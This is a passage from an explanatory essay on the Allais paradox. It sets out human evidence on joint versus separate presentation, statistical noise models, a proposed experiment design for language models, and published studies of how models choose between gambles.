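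The results for the pair with 40 shared marbles fit the explanation that the split display helped people see that the shared marbles were irrelevant. That explanation doesn't account for the pair with 80, where opposite reversals became more common than Allais reversals, because people who ignored the shared marbles should not have reversed in either direction. Birnbaum and Schmidt propose instead that people like a gamble better when its best prize appears on two lines. For example, when the shared marbles pay $98, the split display gives the riskier gamble a second line with its top prize, and the share choosing it rose from 25 to 60 percent in the first group. A display can therefore remove Allais reversals by making people more likely to choose one gamble, much as an ordered price list can make answers more consistent while changing what people choose.

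### Do people notice the connection?

People have to notice that the two problems are related before they can correct a conflict between their answers, or feel embarrassed by it. Lambdin and Shaffer tested how readily students see what the researcher is testing when they get both versions of a problem (*Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, 2009). None of their three problems was an Allais pair, but one was similar. It offered the same two lotteries twice, first with some equal prizes listed under separate marble colours and then with those colours merged.

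Of 72 psychology students, 3 percent could say what the researcher expected to find in the marble problem, even with lenient marking. Seven percent could do so for a problem about awarding or denying custody of a child. The highest share was 32 percent, for a choice between disease programmes described first in lives saved and then in deaths. The students had understood the task, since 88 percent identified the hypothesis in an easy practice example.

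In a separate experiment, 89 students answered the same three problems. Most chose the better marble lottery when the colours were separate, but not when they were merged. Putting both versions on one page instead of two did not significantly change the answers. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed an effect the size of the 15-point gap between Cox and colleagues' preview and no-preview groups.

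Guessing a researcher's hypothesis is harder than noticing that two questions are alike, so these figures probably understate how many people saw a connection. They still make it unlikely that most people given an ordinary Allais pair feel much pressure to look consistent. If reversals are less common when both problems appear on the same page and nobody has pointed out the conflict, that is probably because a minority spot it, or because of some simpler habit such as giving the same kind of answer twice.

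### What fewer reversals would reveal about preferences

A fall in reversals would show that at least some people's answers depend on what else they can see, but not that the joint answers are the true ones. People can make consistent choices without accepting the rule that requires them. In a 1979 study by MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson, 10 of 19 people chose entirely in line with expected utility on common-consequence problems, yet on average they rated its rules lower than a rule that favoured certainty. The sample was tiny and the ratings are only averages, but they are a reason not to infer agreement with the axiom from a pair of answers.

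Changing the order of the problems would help to distinguish correction from matching, in both people and language models. People who match their second answer to their first will tend to choose the safer option both times if Problem 1 comes first, and the riskier option both times if Problem 2 does. Someone who has worked out which gamble she prefers on the eleven tickets should give the same answer in either order.

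A later choice would be even more informative. If people have really changed their minds, they should choose as they did after the correction when they are given only Problem 2 some months later, with different prizes and no table. If they go back to their old answer, the joint presentation changed what they said that day but not how they usually choose.

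## How can an effect of presentation be told from chance?

Suppose a language model gives one safer and one riskier answer 62 percent of the time when it receives the two Allais problems in separate conversations, and 31 percent of the time when it receives them in the same conversation. The inconsistency seems to have halved. The model may have worked out how the problems relate, but it may also have repeated its first answer or become less erratic. Some of the original disagreement may also have been random rather than the result of conflicting preferences.

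### How often unrelated answers disagree

Let p be the safe rate in Problem 1 and q the safe rate in Problem 2. (These letters stood for gambles in the independence axiom.) Answers from fresh conversations are independent, so an Allais reversal has probability p(1 − q) and an opposite reversal has probability (1 − p)q. Together they give the disagreement rate:

Independent answers: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q − 2pq

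Within one conversation, the second answer can depend on the first. Let c be the covariance between them, which is the amount by which the probability of two safe answers exceeds pq. An Allais reversal then has probability p − pq − c, and an opposite reversal q − pq − c. It follows that:

Disagreement rate: p + q − 2pq − 2c

Allais reversals minus opposite reversals: p − q

Positive covariance lowers the rate of each kind of reversal by the same amount, so it does not change the difference between the two rates. Safe answers to both problems cannot be more common than safe answers to either one, so covariance cannot lower the disagreement rate below |p − q|.

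If a model picks each option half the time in both problems, its separate answers will disagree 50 percent of the time, although it treats the two problems identically. If it always repeats its first answer when both problems are in one conversation, disagreement falls to zero, but the rate of safe choices stays at 50 percent in each problem. A researcher who counted only reversals would report that joint presentation had removed the Allais paradox, although the model's separate answers had differed only by chance.

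When p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, separate answers disagree 62 percent of the time, with 56 percent Allais reversals and 6 percent opposite ones. The largest possible covariance is 0.06, which removes the opposite reversals and leaves 50 percent Allais reversals. Correlation cannot bring disagreement below 50 percent unless the safe rates also change.

Raw reversal rates therefore exaggerate the benefit of joint presentation, because any link between the answers registers as an improvement. Researchers also need to compare the gap p − q under joint and separate presentation. For example, in Cox and colleagues' common-ratio pair, a preview reduced mixed choices without shrinking this gap.

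The gap is not enough either, because copying can shrink it. The table starts with the same model and shows three things that could happen when it sees both problems:

| What happens | Safe rate, Problem 1 | Safe rate, Problem 2 | Gap | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 62% |
| The answers are linked as closely as possible, but the safe rates stay the same | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 50% |
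| Half of the second answers copy the first | 80% | 55% | 25 points | 31% |
| The model chooses in Problem 2 as it does in Problem 1, independently each time | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 32% |

The last two rows have almost the same disagreement rate, but the model has stopped treating the problems differently only in the last row. If a fraction k of second answers copies the first and the rest are unaffected, the gap and the disagreement rate are both multiplied by 1 − k. Copying is therefore a plausible explanation when both have halved.

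These formulas apply to one model facing one fixed pair of texts, so a researcher who uses several sets of prizes has to calculate the baseline for each set and then average the results. Suppose the model picks the safer gamble 90 percent of the time in both problems with one set of prizes and 10 percent of the time with another. Separate answers disagree 18 percent of the time with either set. But the average safe rate is 50 percent in each problem, and putting that into the formula gives a baseline of 50 percent. Joint presentation would then appear to remove 32 points of disagreement even if it had no effect.

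### How noise mimics the common-ratio effect

Random error can also create the gap p − q. Someone might calculate the expected utility of each gamble, add an independent random error to each result, and take the gamble with the higher total. She would pick the better gamble more often when its advantage was larger relative to the errors.

Suppose a chooser's utilities obey the independence axiom exactly, but normally distributed noise affects her choices. In the first problem of a common-ratio pair, the safer gamble's utility advantage equals one standard deviation of the noise, so she chooses it 84 percent of the time. In the second problem, the advantage is only a quarter as large, so she chooses the safer gamble 60 percent of the time. If her errors in the two problems are independent, she produces 34 percent Allais reversals and 10 percent opposite ones, which looks like a systematic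 violation of the axiom.

A common-consequence pair does not have this difficulty under the same assumption, because the shared outcome cancels and the safer gamble's advantage is the same in both choices. With the same noise, the safer gamble is chosen 84 percent of the time in each.

However, the noise may differ between the two problems, because a problem with a guaranteed option could be easier to judge. If the noise were twice as large in the second problem, the rate of safe choices would fall from 84 to 69 percent in a common-consequence pair too.

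Presentation may also change the noise in a model's answers. If showing both common-ratio problems together cut the noise to a quarter of its level under separate presentation, the rates of choosing the safe option would rise from 84 and 60 percent to nearly 100 and 84 percent, even with the same underlying preferences. The two answers, if independent, would then disagree 16 percent of the time instead of 43 percent.

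### Paired choices and paired valuations

Economists disagree about how much of the human evidence this kind of noise explains. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argue that choices reveal little about an underlying common-ratio preference unless one makes strong assumptions about noise.

In an appendix to a draft of the same paper, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) show how large a difference noise alone could produce between the two problems. In their example, half the people prefer the safer gamble in both problems, but while they never err in the first, they choose at random in the second. The other half prefer the riskier gamble in both, choose at random in the first problem and never err in the second. People therefore choose the safer gamble 75 percent of the time in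 the first problem and 25 percent in the second, although everyone's preferences satisfy expected utility.

If each person chooses their preferred gamble at least half the time, noise can produce any gap in safe rates of up to 50 points. Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio pair had safe rates of 80 and 35 percent, so its 45-point gap is within this limit, but the 65-point gap in their common-consequence pair exceeds it.

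McGranaghan and colleagues asked people for valuations instead. In one task, a person states the certain sum that she would value as much as, say, an 80 percent chance of $30. In the second task, she states the sum for which a 20 percent chance of winning it would be as good as a 16 percent chance of $30. Under expected utility the two sums are equal, because dividing both probabilities by five doesn't change the sum that makes her indifferent. A common-ratio preference makes the second sum larger.

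McGranaghan and colleagues compared valuations from 900 online participants in 30 versions of the task and found no systematic common-ratio preference. Half of the versions asked for the larger prize instead of the smaller one. The draft appendix reports how many people gave the higher valuation in each direction. Five versions leaned significantly in Allais's direction and 11 in the reverse.

In April 2026, Echenique and Tserenjigmid challenged both the description of noise and the use of valuations in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. They argue that if each gamble has a separate error, the resulting choices no longer represent expected utility. In their example, $10 for certain has a utility of 8 and a 90 percent chance of $30 has an expected utility of 10.8. Each gets an error between −1 and 1, so the chooser never takes the $10. When the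 probabilities are divided by four, the expected utilities fall to 2 and 2.7 but the errors stay as large as before, so the chooser takes the $10 gamble 21 percent of the time.

They prefer a model in which a person's utility function varies from one occasion to the next but always ranks gambles by their expected utility. In this model, scaling the probabilities cannot change how often the person chooses the safer gamble, so any difference in that rate counts against expected-utility theory.

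Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that errors can make average valuations differ even when the preference is the same. Suppose the utility of a sum is its square root, so that a 60 percent chance of $100 has an expected utility of 6 and is worth $36. An error of plus or minus 1 in utility changes the valuation to $49 or $25, with an average of $37. Now make the probabilities a quarter as large, so that the valuation is the sum that makes a 25 percent chance of it as good as a 15 percent chance of $100. Without error, the valuation is still $36, but the same error now counts four times as much and changes it to $100 or $4. The average is $52, which is $15 higher than before. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with suitable errors and enough risk aversion, expected utility is compatible with any pair of positive average valuations. Counting how often each valuation is higher avoids this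 problem, but the count can mislead if the errors in the two valuations are related in certain ways.

This weakens valuations as a general test, but it doesn't explain the result from the 900 participants. For a risk-averse person with additive noise of equal size in both problems, the averages are biased towards showing a common-ratio effect. McGranaghan and colleagues noted this bias and still found no systematic effect.

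Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a stricter test of choices, which rejects expected utility only if the majority choice changes, with the safe rate above 50 percent in one problem and below 50 percent in the other. Ordinary additive noise can move a safe rate towards 50 percent but not past it. They applied this test to the 143 experimental designs in the meta-analysis by Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2023), *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, and found a common-ratio effect in 41 percent and the reverse in 7 percent. In McGranaghan and colleagues' choice data, each pattern appeared in 10 percent of the experiments.

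The stricter test isn't entirely conclusive for human groups, because the mixed population with safe rates of 75 and 25 percent also fails it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a researcher who allows for such flexible noise will almost never reject expected utility. They simulated 10,000 experiments on a chooser who clearly violated expected utility. The stricter test detected the violation in 9,727 of them, and the flexible standard in 3.

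Repeating the questions avoids some of the trouble with mixed populations. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, had 115 students make each choice 11 times and recorded how long they took. Students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42 percent of cases. Close decisions usually take people longer, so response times contain information about preferences that choices alone do not. In the paper's test, a student counts as preferring the safer gamble if, for every cutoff time, at least half of the answers given within that time were for the safer gamble.

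In three common-ratio pairs, 9 to 14 percent of students whose preferences the test could identify preferred the riskier gamble in the first problem, and 52 to 65 percent did in the second. Two of three common-consequence pairs showed a smaller shift, and the third showed none. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that noise cannot explain either effect. They could identify preferences slightly more often when one option was certain (93 against 86 percent), which suggests that noise may be smaller in those problems.

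McGranaghan's team has since reported results closer to those of its critics. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, February 2026) covers valuations and choices from 2,102 people across 20 combinations of probabilities. Near the classic numbers, the valuations showed both Allais effects. Across much of the rest of the range, they showed a modest common-ratio effect and a pronounced common-consequence effect in the opposite direction. The choices had the same pattern on average. So the disagreement is partly about which gambles to test, and an experiment with a single pair of problems could easily give a misleading result.

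### A decisive experiment on language models

A language model is easier to test than a group of students in one respect, because when the same model answers the same text many times, differences between people cannot cause the majority to change. The stricter test also remains valid when the temperature changes, since for a one-letter answer, temperature can move a safe rate closer to or further from 50 percent but not across it. Temperature can change p − q, however, so every part of the experiment should use the same temperature and reasoning setting.

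The experiment needs five arms:

| Arm | In context when the model answers Problem 2 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Problem 2 | Measures p and q without any contact between the problems |
| Two-turn | Problem 1, the model's answer, Problem 2 | Measures the effect of an earlier Allais problem and answer |
| Same-prompt | Both problems, and the first answer if the model has already written it | Measures the effect of seeing both problems before answering |
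| Unrelated first gamble | A different choice, an answer to it, Problem 2 | Measures the effect of any earlier gamble |
| Assigned first answer | Problem 1, an answer chosen by a coin toss, Problem 2 | Measures the effect of the earlier answer itself |

The last two arms have a human precedent in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment* (Wilcox, 2024). Each of 204 people made 100 choices on separate screens, with one chosen at random for payment. Twelve of the choices appeared twice, 50 choices apart. Wilcox placed a different choice just before each appearance. Most people would favour the riskier gamble in one of these preceding choices and the safer gamble in the other. People were very slightly more likely to repeat the kind of answer they had just given, but this effect was smaller than its standard error.

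Wilcox could only encourage a particular first answer, but a researcher studying a model can write one into the conversation. If there is no hidden reasoning, a conversation containing an assigned answer is identical to one in which the model gave that answer itself. Assigning answers is useful because a model that chooses the safer gamble 98 percent of the time gives very few riskier first answers to study. Choosing the assigned answer by coin toss also prevents the prizes or wording from influencing both the first answer and the second. If a model keeps its earlier reasoning in context, an assigned answer lacks the reasoning that would normally come with it, so the researcher should switch reasoning off when assigning answers.

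Let s be the safe rate in Problem 2 after an assigned safer answer, and t the rate after an assigned riskier one. For a fixed pair of texts without hidden reasoning, these two numbers predict the two-turn results:

Safe rate in Problem 2: ps + (1 − p)t

Covariance between the answers: p(1 − p)(s − t)

A large s − t shows that the first answer influences the second, but not why. The researcher should also assign answers in the unrelated-gamble arm. If the difference is just as large there, the model probably tends to repeat the kind of answer already in the conversation. If it is much larger after Problem 1, the relation between the two Allais problems probably matters. Half of the joint conversations should also present Problem 2 first, to help distinguish copying from correction.

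The main test should use common-consequence pairs, with common-ratio pairs as a secondary test, and unfamiliar numbers to make recall of a textbook answer less likely. One such pair might be:

- Problem 1: 1,730 for certain, or a gamble that pays 1,890 with probability 27 percent, 1,730 with probability 71 percent and nothing with probability 2 percent.
- Problem 2: a 29 percent chance of 1,730, or a 27 percent chance of 1,890, with nothing otherwise.

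In each problem, the riskier option's expected value is about nine higher, as in Kahneman and Tversky's version. A model may still recognise the puzzle because changing the numbers doesn't hide its structure.

It helps to test a range of values for the smaller prize, because even a chooser who violates the independence axiom will make the same choice in both problems if one option is far better. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated such a chooser on 3,645 common-ratio pairs, only 383 produced an Allais reversal. Testing a range also shows where the share of safe choices crosses 50 percent in each problem. Expected utility with ordinary additive noise predicts that both crossings occur at the same prize, however large the noise is.

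The order of the options and their letters need to be randomised separately for each problem, because models can favour a letter or a position. A model that always answers "A" will then have a safe rate of 50 percent in both problems, and its two answers will disagree half the time, as they should for a model that ignores the gambles. Letters and positions should also vary independently of each other, which gives four layouts for each problem and 16 for the pair.

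With 400 independent answers to each problem, the standard error of p − q in the separate arm is:

√[p(1 − p)/400 + q(1 − q)/400] ≤ √(0.25/400 + 0.25/400) = 0.035

With 400 separate answers to each problem, the standard error of the gap in choice rates between the two problems is at most 3.5 percentage points. In a joint arm with 400 conversations, positive covariance between the two answers in a conversation makes the standard error smaller, while negative covariance could raise it to as much as 5 points. The effect of presentation is the difference between the joint arm's gap and the separate arm's gap. If answers in the joint arm are uncorrelated or positively correlated, the standard error of this difference is at most 5 points, so 400 answers to each problem in each arm would be enough to reliably detect a change of about 14 points. Detecting a change of 5 points could take about 3,100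 answers to each problem in each arm.

Those answers have to contain new information. At temperature 0, 400 runs of the same text may give the same answer 400 times. Even with random sampling, 400 answers about one set of prizes measure the model's behaviour only on that set. To support a claim about Allais problems in general, the researcher should spread the answers over many sets of prizes and probabilities, and estimate the uncertainty from how much the effect varies between sets.

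## What do language models choose when each problem is posed alone?

A language model can answer the two Allais problems consistently in separate conversations, without connecting them, by choosing the option with the higher average payout in each. In Kahneman and Tversky's common-consequence pair, the riskier gamble has the higher average in both problems. The same is true of their common-ratio pair, where its average is 200 higher in the first problem and 50 higher in the second. A model that chooses this way will therefore take the riskier gamble all four times.

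Choosing the option with the higher average payoff maximizes expected utility when utility equals the amount of money, so it always satisfies the independence axiom. A model that chooses this way already answers the two problems consistently when it sees them separately, so presenting them together could only preserve or reduce that consistency.

A model that answers from a general impression of the wording has no such safeguard. It may choose the safer option in Problem 1 because that option offers a certain sum, but Problem 2 contains no certain sum. A researcher needs to know how a model answers one problem alone before asking whether joint presentation helps it.

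### The first Allais tests

*A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT*, a 2023 workshop paper, tested text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, on the Allais paradox. The model violated independence, but in the opposite direction to people, becoming more cautious where people take more risk. The abstract gives no sample size and does not specify whether the two problems were posed in the same conversation, so the result may reflect a handful of answers or a tendency to favour one label.

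A year later, GPT-4 showed no violation. Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2024), in *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, gave the June 2023 version both of Kahneman and Tversky's pairs, with the prizes in dollars and the temperature at 0. GPT-4 took the riskier gamble in all four problems, and in each reply it calculated the expected values before choosing. The paper prints one reply to each problem, and none mentions another problem. This is consistent with separate conversations but doesn't prove that Nobandegani and colleagues used them.

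GPT-4 chose the riskier option in all four problems, but its replies differed. In both problems with a certain option, it added after its calculation that a risk-averse chooser might prefer the guaranteed sum, a remark it didn't make in the other two. The guarantee therefore affected what GPT-4 wrote, even though it didn't change the answer. Because the replies were generated at temperature 0, they can't show how close GPT-4 came to choosing differently. Sampled repeatedly at a higher temperature, it might have chosen the safe option 30 percent of the time in Problem 1 and 2 percent in Problem 2, and still have chosen the riskier option in all four problems at temperature 0.

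Puutio and Do also found violations, in GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, a model they call GPT-Mini, and DeepSeek. They collected 1,600 completions across four kinds of test, one using Allais-type lotteries. The models violated independence 36 percent of the time on average, a pattern Puutio and Do describe as strikingly human-like. But a model that favors the same gamble in both problems, picking it about 76 percent of the time in each, would also contradict itself in 36 percent of separate pairs, even with no Allais effect. The abstract does not report the direction of the violations, which would distinguish the two cases, or how the conversations were arranged.

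No published experiment appears to have given the leading models of 2026 the two problems of a standard Allais pair in separate conversations. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), which tests other gambles, asks the model to treat the second of two scenarios as completely separate, but the first scenario remains in the context window. The evidence on newer models comes from related tests.

### A test of independence with and without reasoning

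In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the axiom directly. They had a model choose between two lotteries, then between mixtures of each lottery with the same third one, and counted a violation if the preference changed. They used small models whose weights are public, including Alibaba's Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on and off. The model could answer A, B or "Indifferent", and the software always took the most likely token. Each sample prompt contains a single problem, but in describing the test they do not say whether every prompt started a new conversation.

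Tak and colleagues chart the compliance rate for each axiom and conclude that models complied more consistently when they reasoned before answering. But the example they give of the independence test is much easier than an Allais problem:

- Option A: $30 with probability 67 percent, otherwise $10.
- Option B: $20 with probability 67 percent, otherwise $10.

Option A pays more in one case and the same in the other. Allais would have taken it, and he would also have taken $30 over $20 before the mixing. The prompt also instructs the model to maximise its monetary gain. If the other items resemble this one, a model that fails has probably misread the gambles or chosen an option by its label, and a model that passes could still reverse its preference on an Allais pair.

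Their experiments on attitudes to risk are more informative, because the prompts set no goal. Each model chose between a certain sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30 to 70 percent chance of a prize. The gamble's average payoff was 5 to 15 percent above or below the certain sum. With reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model they used switched sharply from the certain sum to the gamble where the two were equal on average. Models without reasoning often took the gamble at nearly the same rate whether it paid more or less on average than the certain sum.

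Tak and colleagues also estimated how the model weighted probabilities, using a formula in which a probability p receives the weight:

w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α]

When α and β are both 1, the weight equals the probability. Smaller values of α exaggerate the difference between 99 percent and certainty, which is enough to produce an Allais reversal. Take α = 0.65 and β = 1, with money at face value, and apply the weights to the chance of winning at least each sum, as rank-dependent utility does. In Problem 1, the 99 percent chance of at least 2,400 gets a weight of 0.951 and the 33 percent chance of another 100 gets 0.343:

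Problem 1, riskier: 0.951 × 2,400 + 0.343 × 100 ≈ 2,317, which is less than the certain 2,400

Problem 2, riskier: 0.3432 × 2,500 ≈ 858

Problem 2, safer: 0.3497 × 2,400 ≈ 839

Qwen3 with reasoning gave outcomes weights close to their stated probabilities and valued money almost at face value. A chooser with those two properties maximises expected value and doesn't reverse. This is indirect evidence that a reasoning model would pass an Allais test, but it comes from one very small model and simple gambles with a single prize.

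### How far current models calculate

Other work finds a similar effect of reasoning. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which models chose almost perfectly when they worked step by step. Without those steps, their choices were noisy and sometimes did not depend on the probabilities at all. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) also reports a contrast between reasoning and conversational models in a study of 20 models.

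Newer models follow expected value closely, though not equally closely. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often six models took a gamble over a sure option. These are the rates in the condition that the paper labels "single":

| Model | Gamble has the higher average | Gamble has the lower average | Averages are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
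| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |

GPT-5 nano comes very close to the ideal calculator, while GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles that were worse on average.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) compared successive OpenAI models. Each model chose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, and the researchers estimated the sure amount at which it was indifferent. Someone who maximises expected value prefers the gamble to a sure 9 tokens, but prefers a sure 11 tokens to the gamble, which gives an estimate of about 9.5 under their method. The estimate rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The newer models also changed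 their answers less when the wording or format changed. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that calculation explains both trends, since arithmetic gives the same result however the question is phrased.

If they are right, consistency on an Allais pair would be little evidence about whether a model uses the independence axiom. The model may apply the same arithmetic to any problem that states its probabilities and prizes, without any principle about mixtures of gambles.

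The calculation does not always determine the choice. In the same research, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for dollar gambles with an average payout of $10, but for gambles averaging $10 million it would accept a sure sum about 8 percent below the average. Those gambles paid half or one and a half times their average, with even odds. An expected-utility chooser who accepts that discount values money at roughly its 0.4th power. With Kahneman and Tversky's prizes, any power below about 0.73 favours the safer gamble in both problems, so caution is compatible with independence. However, a model probably does not raise sums to the power 0.4 in its reasoning. It may calculate the averages and then adjust for risk, and the adjustment could be larger when one option is guaranteed.

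A standard Allais pair could miss this because the riskier gamble always wins on average. It would be useful to test a pair in which the averages are equal:

- Problem 1: 3,300 for certain, or 3,400 with probability 33 percent, 3,300 with probability 66 percent and nothing with probability 1 percent.
- Problem 2: a 34 percent chance of 3,300, or a 33 percent chance of 3,400, with nothing otherwise.

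Both options are worth 3,300 on average in Problem 1 and 1,122 in Problem 2. Five of the six models in the table preferred the sure option when the averages were equal. A model that breaks ties this way can choose the sure option in Problem 1, but neither option is certain in Problem 2, so it needs another reason to choose. It could then produce Allais reversals despite having passed the standard test.

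Calculation also seems to depend on the form of the question. A preregistered experiment in 2026, whose write-up is still a draft, made 25,920 independent requests to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5. Some requests asked the model to choose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, while others asked for a selling price for one of the two gambles. In the main format, the models chose one gamble but put a higher price on the other 48 percent of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 31 percent at the highest. In most of these conflicts, they chose the safer gamble and put a higher price on the riskier one. Random variation cannot explain all the conflicts, because even pairing the answers to minimise them would leave 27 percent in conflict at the highest settings.

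These conflicts don't violate the independence axiom, which concerns what happens when the gambles change. But a model that used average payouts for both tasks would never choose one gamble and price the other higher. So even with extensive reasoning, these models did not use the same calculation for both tasks, and they may not use the same one for both Allais problems either.

### Label and position habits

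When a model has to answer immediately, an option's letter can matter as much as its contents. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios by producing a single letter, without reasoning first. Every request went to an isolated session, so this was separate presentation in the strict sense. All twelve models were risk-averse.

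The experiment does not test the independence axiom, the one behind the Allais paradox. Each prompt described a portfolio by its expected return and standard deviation, with no individual outcomes that a researcher could replace or mix. The models did poorly on a test with a similar name, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same when a third option, worse than both, is added. But someone can fail this test without making an Allais reversal, and vice versa.

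Buchanan and Foster also labelled the same portfolio both A and B. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of the two letters:

1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / [P(A) + P(B)]

An even split of probability between the two letters scores 1. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 0.836, which corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42. GPT-4o averaged 0.009 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000 to three decimal places, so both put nearly all the probability on one letter.

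Buchanan and Foster point out that this habit costs nothing when the portfolios are identical. It matters more when they are merely close, and the options in an Allais problem are very close. The riskier gamble's advantage in Problem 1 is less than half a percent of the certain sum. Newer models can have the same trouble. Changing which option came first moved Claude Opus 5's point of indifference by 0.95 tokens in the research by Mikaelson and colleagues, compared with no movement for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. (Their text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but their own figures show that it varied most.)

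Randomising the labels prevents a model's habit of picking one letter from favouring either gamble, but the habit can still create a false gap between the two problems. Suppose a model slightly prefers the safer gamble in both problems, by one logit. Logits are the raw scores from which the software computes token probabilities. At temperature 1, a one-logit advantage gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, so a model with no label habit would pick the safer gamble 73 percent of the time.

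Suppose that in Problem 2 the letter A gets three extra logits, perhaps because the options look more alike. The model then picks the safer gamble 98 percent of the time when that gamble is labeled A and 12 percent of the time when it is labeled B, an average of 55 percent. A researcher would see the safe rate fall by 18 points from Problem 1 to Problem 2 and might call it an Allais effect, although the model's preference between the gambles has not changed.

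Buchanan and Foster remove the label's contribution by swapping the labels and taking half the difference between the two results. In the example, A leads B by four logits when A is the safer gamble and by two when A is the riskier one. Half the difference between these leads is one logit, which is the safer gamble's true advantage. If a company doesn't reveal the logits, a researcher can estimate A's lead in each layout from the choice rates, provided that neither rate is 0 or 100 percent. An Allais experiment should compare these corrected advantages as well as the safe rates.

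### Recognising the puzzle

A model that learned about the paradox in training could recognise Kahneman and Tversky's numbers from a single problem. It might then repeat the choices most people made, reproducing the Allais reversal, or apply the lesson about expected utility and give matching answers to the two problems. In either case, its answers would not show how it handles an unfamiliar choice.

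Familiar text can also make the arithmetic easier. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 percent of the time when it was 29, probably because 30 appears more often in ordinary writing. GPT-4 also decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent of the time when it was an unlikely string of words.

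If a model becomes less consistent when a researcher changes the prizes in an Allais pair, it may no longer be able to rely on a memorized answer, or it may make more mistakes multiplying unusual numbers. Asking the model separately for the average payout of each option would help distinguish these explanations. If it still calculates the averages correctly but no longer chooses by them, arithmetic errors do not explain the inconsistency.

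Models' choices change even more when the pair is hidden in a story. Mikaelson and colleagues found that models which calculated in abstract problems were often cautious when the gambles were set in realistic situations. Rewording moved the estimated point of indifference by 0.15 to 0.24 on their normalised scale when a poor outcome simply meant less of something, such as revenue or trips, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 when the story gave it a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. In some stories, including one about agricultural policy, most of the instability came from adding an instruction to maximise a stated quantity.

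*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), which tested GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on prospect-theory scenarios, suggests that models may have learned human patterns of choice along with the contexts in which people use them. A story about a hospital could therefore prompt a different pattern from a story about a casino. So an Allais reversal that appears only in a disguised version of the problem does not show that the model had recognised the original. The story may have led the model to choose cautiously instead of calculating, especially if it makes winning nothing sound like a disaster.

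A more revealing test would keep the famous wording but change the correct answer. Suppose Problem 2 raised the chance of winning 2,400 from 34 to 40 percent and kept the 33 percent chance of winning 2,500. The safer gamble would then be worth 960 on average and the riskier one 825. A model that calculates should switch to the safer gamble, while one that repeats the textbook choice will still choose the riskier one.

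## What changes when both problems are in one context window?

No published experiment appears to have compared a language model's answers to the same Allais pair when both problems are in one context window and when they are in separate ones. So nobody knows how large the effect of joint presentation is, or even whether it makes models more consistent. The closest experiments put other linked problems into one prompt, vary how many questions share a context, or have a model choose for a person whose answers to Allais-type problems are already in the context.

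### Linked problems in one prompt

Psychologists often test for inconsistent preferences by asking the same person two related questions. The experiments in *Behavioral Economics of AI* copy this by putting both questions into one request. They do so for pairs about gains and losses, long shots, discounts in shops, waiting for money, urns with unknown contents, and base rates. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered every pair 100 times. None of these is an Allais pair, but in one of them the connection is easier to see than in Allais's problems:

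- Scenario A: the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a certain $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more.
- Scenario B: the model has received $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000.

Both scenarios offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. But like most people, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the certain option in Scenario A and the gamble in Scenario B, and they did so in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B took the certain option in both scenarios in all 100 runs.

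The pair about waiting is more like Allais's. Its first scenario offers $100 today or $110 tomorrow, and the second adds 30 days to both options, so the shared delay corresponds to Allais's shared outcome. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the usual human answers ($100 today, but $110 after 31 days) in all 100 runs, and Llama 3 70B gave them in 93. GPT-4 was consistent in every run.

In the pair about urns, matching answers conflict. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. The model picks an urn for a bet on red and then an urn for a bet on black. All four models picked the known urn both times in every run. Someone who strictly prefers the known urn for both bets must think red makes up less than half of the other urn and black does too. A model that simply gives the same kind of answer twice will therefore look consistent on an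 Allais pair and inconsistent on this one.

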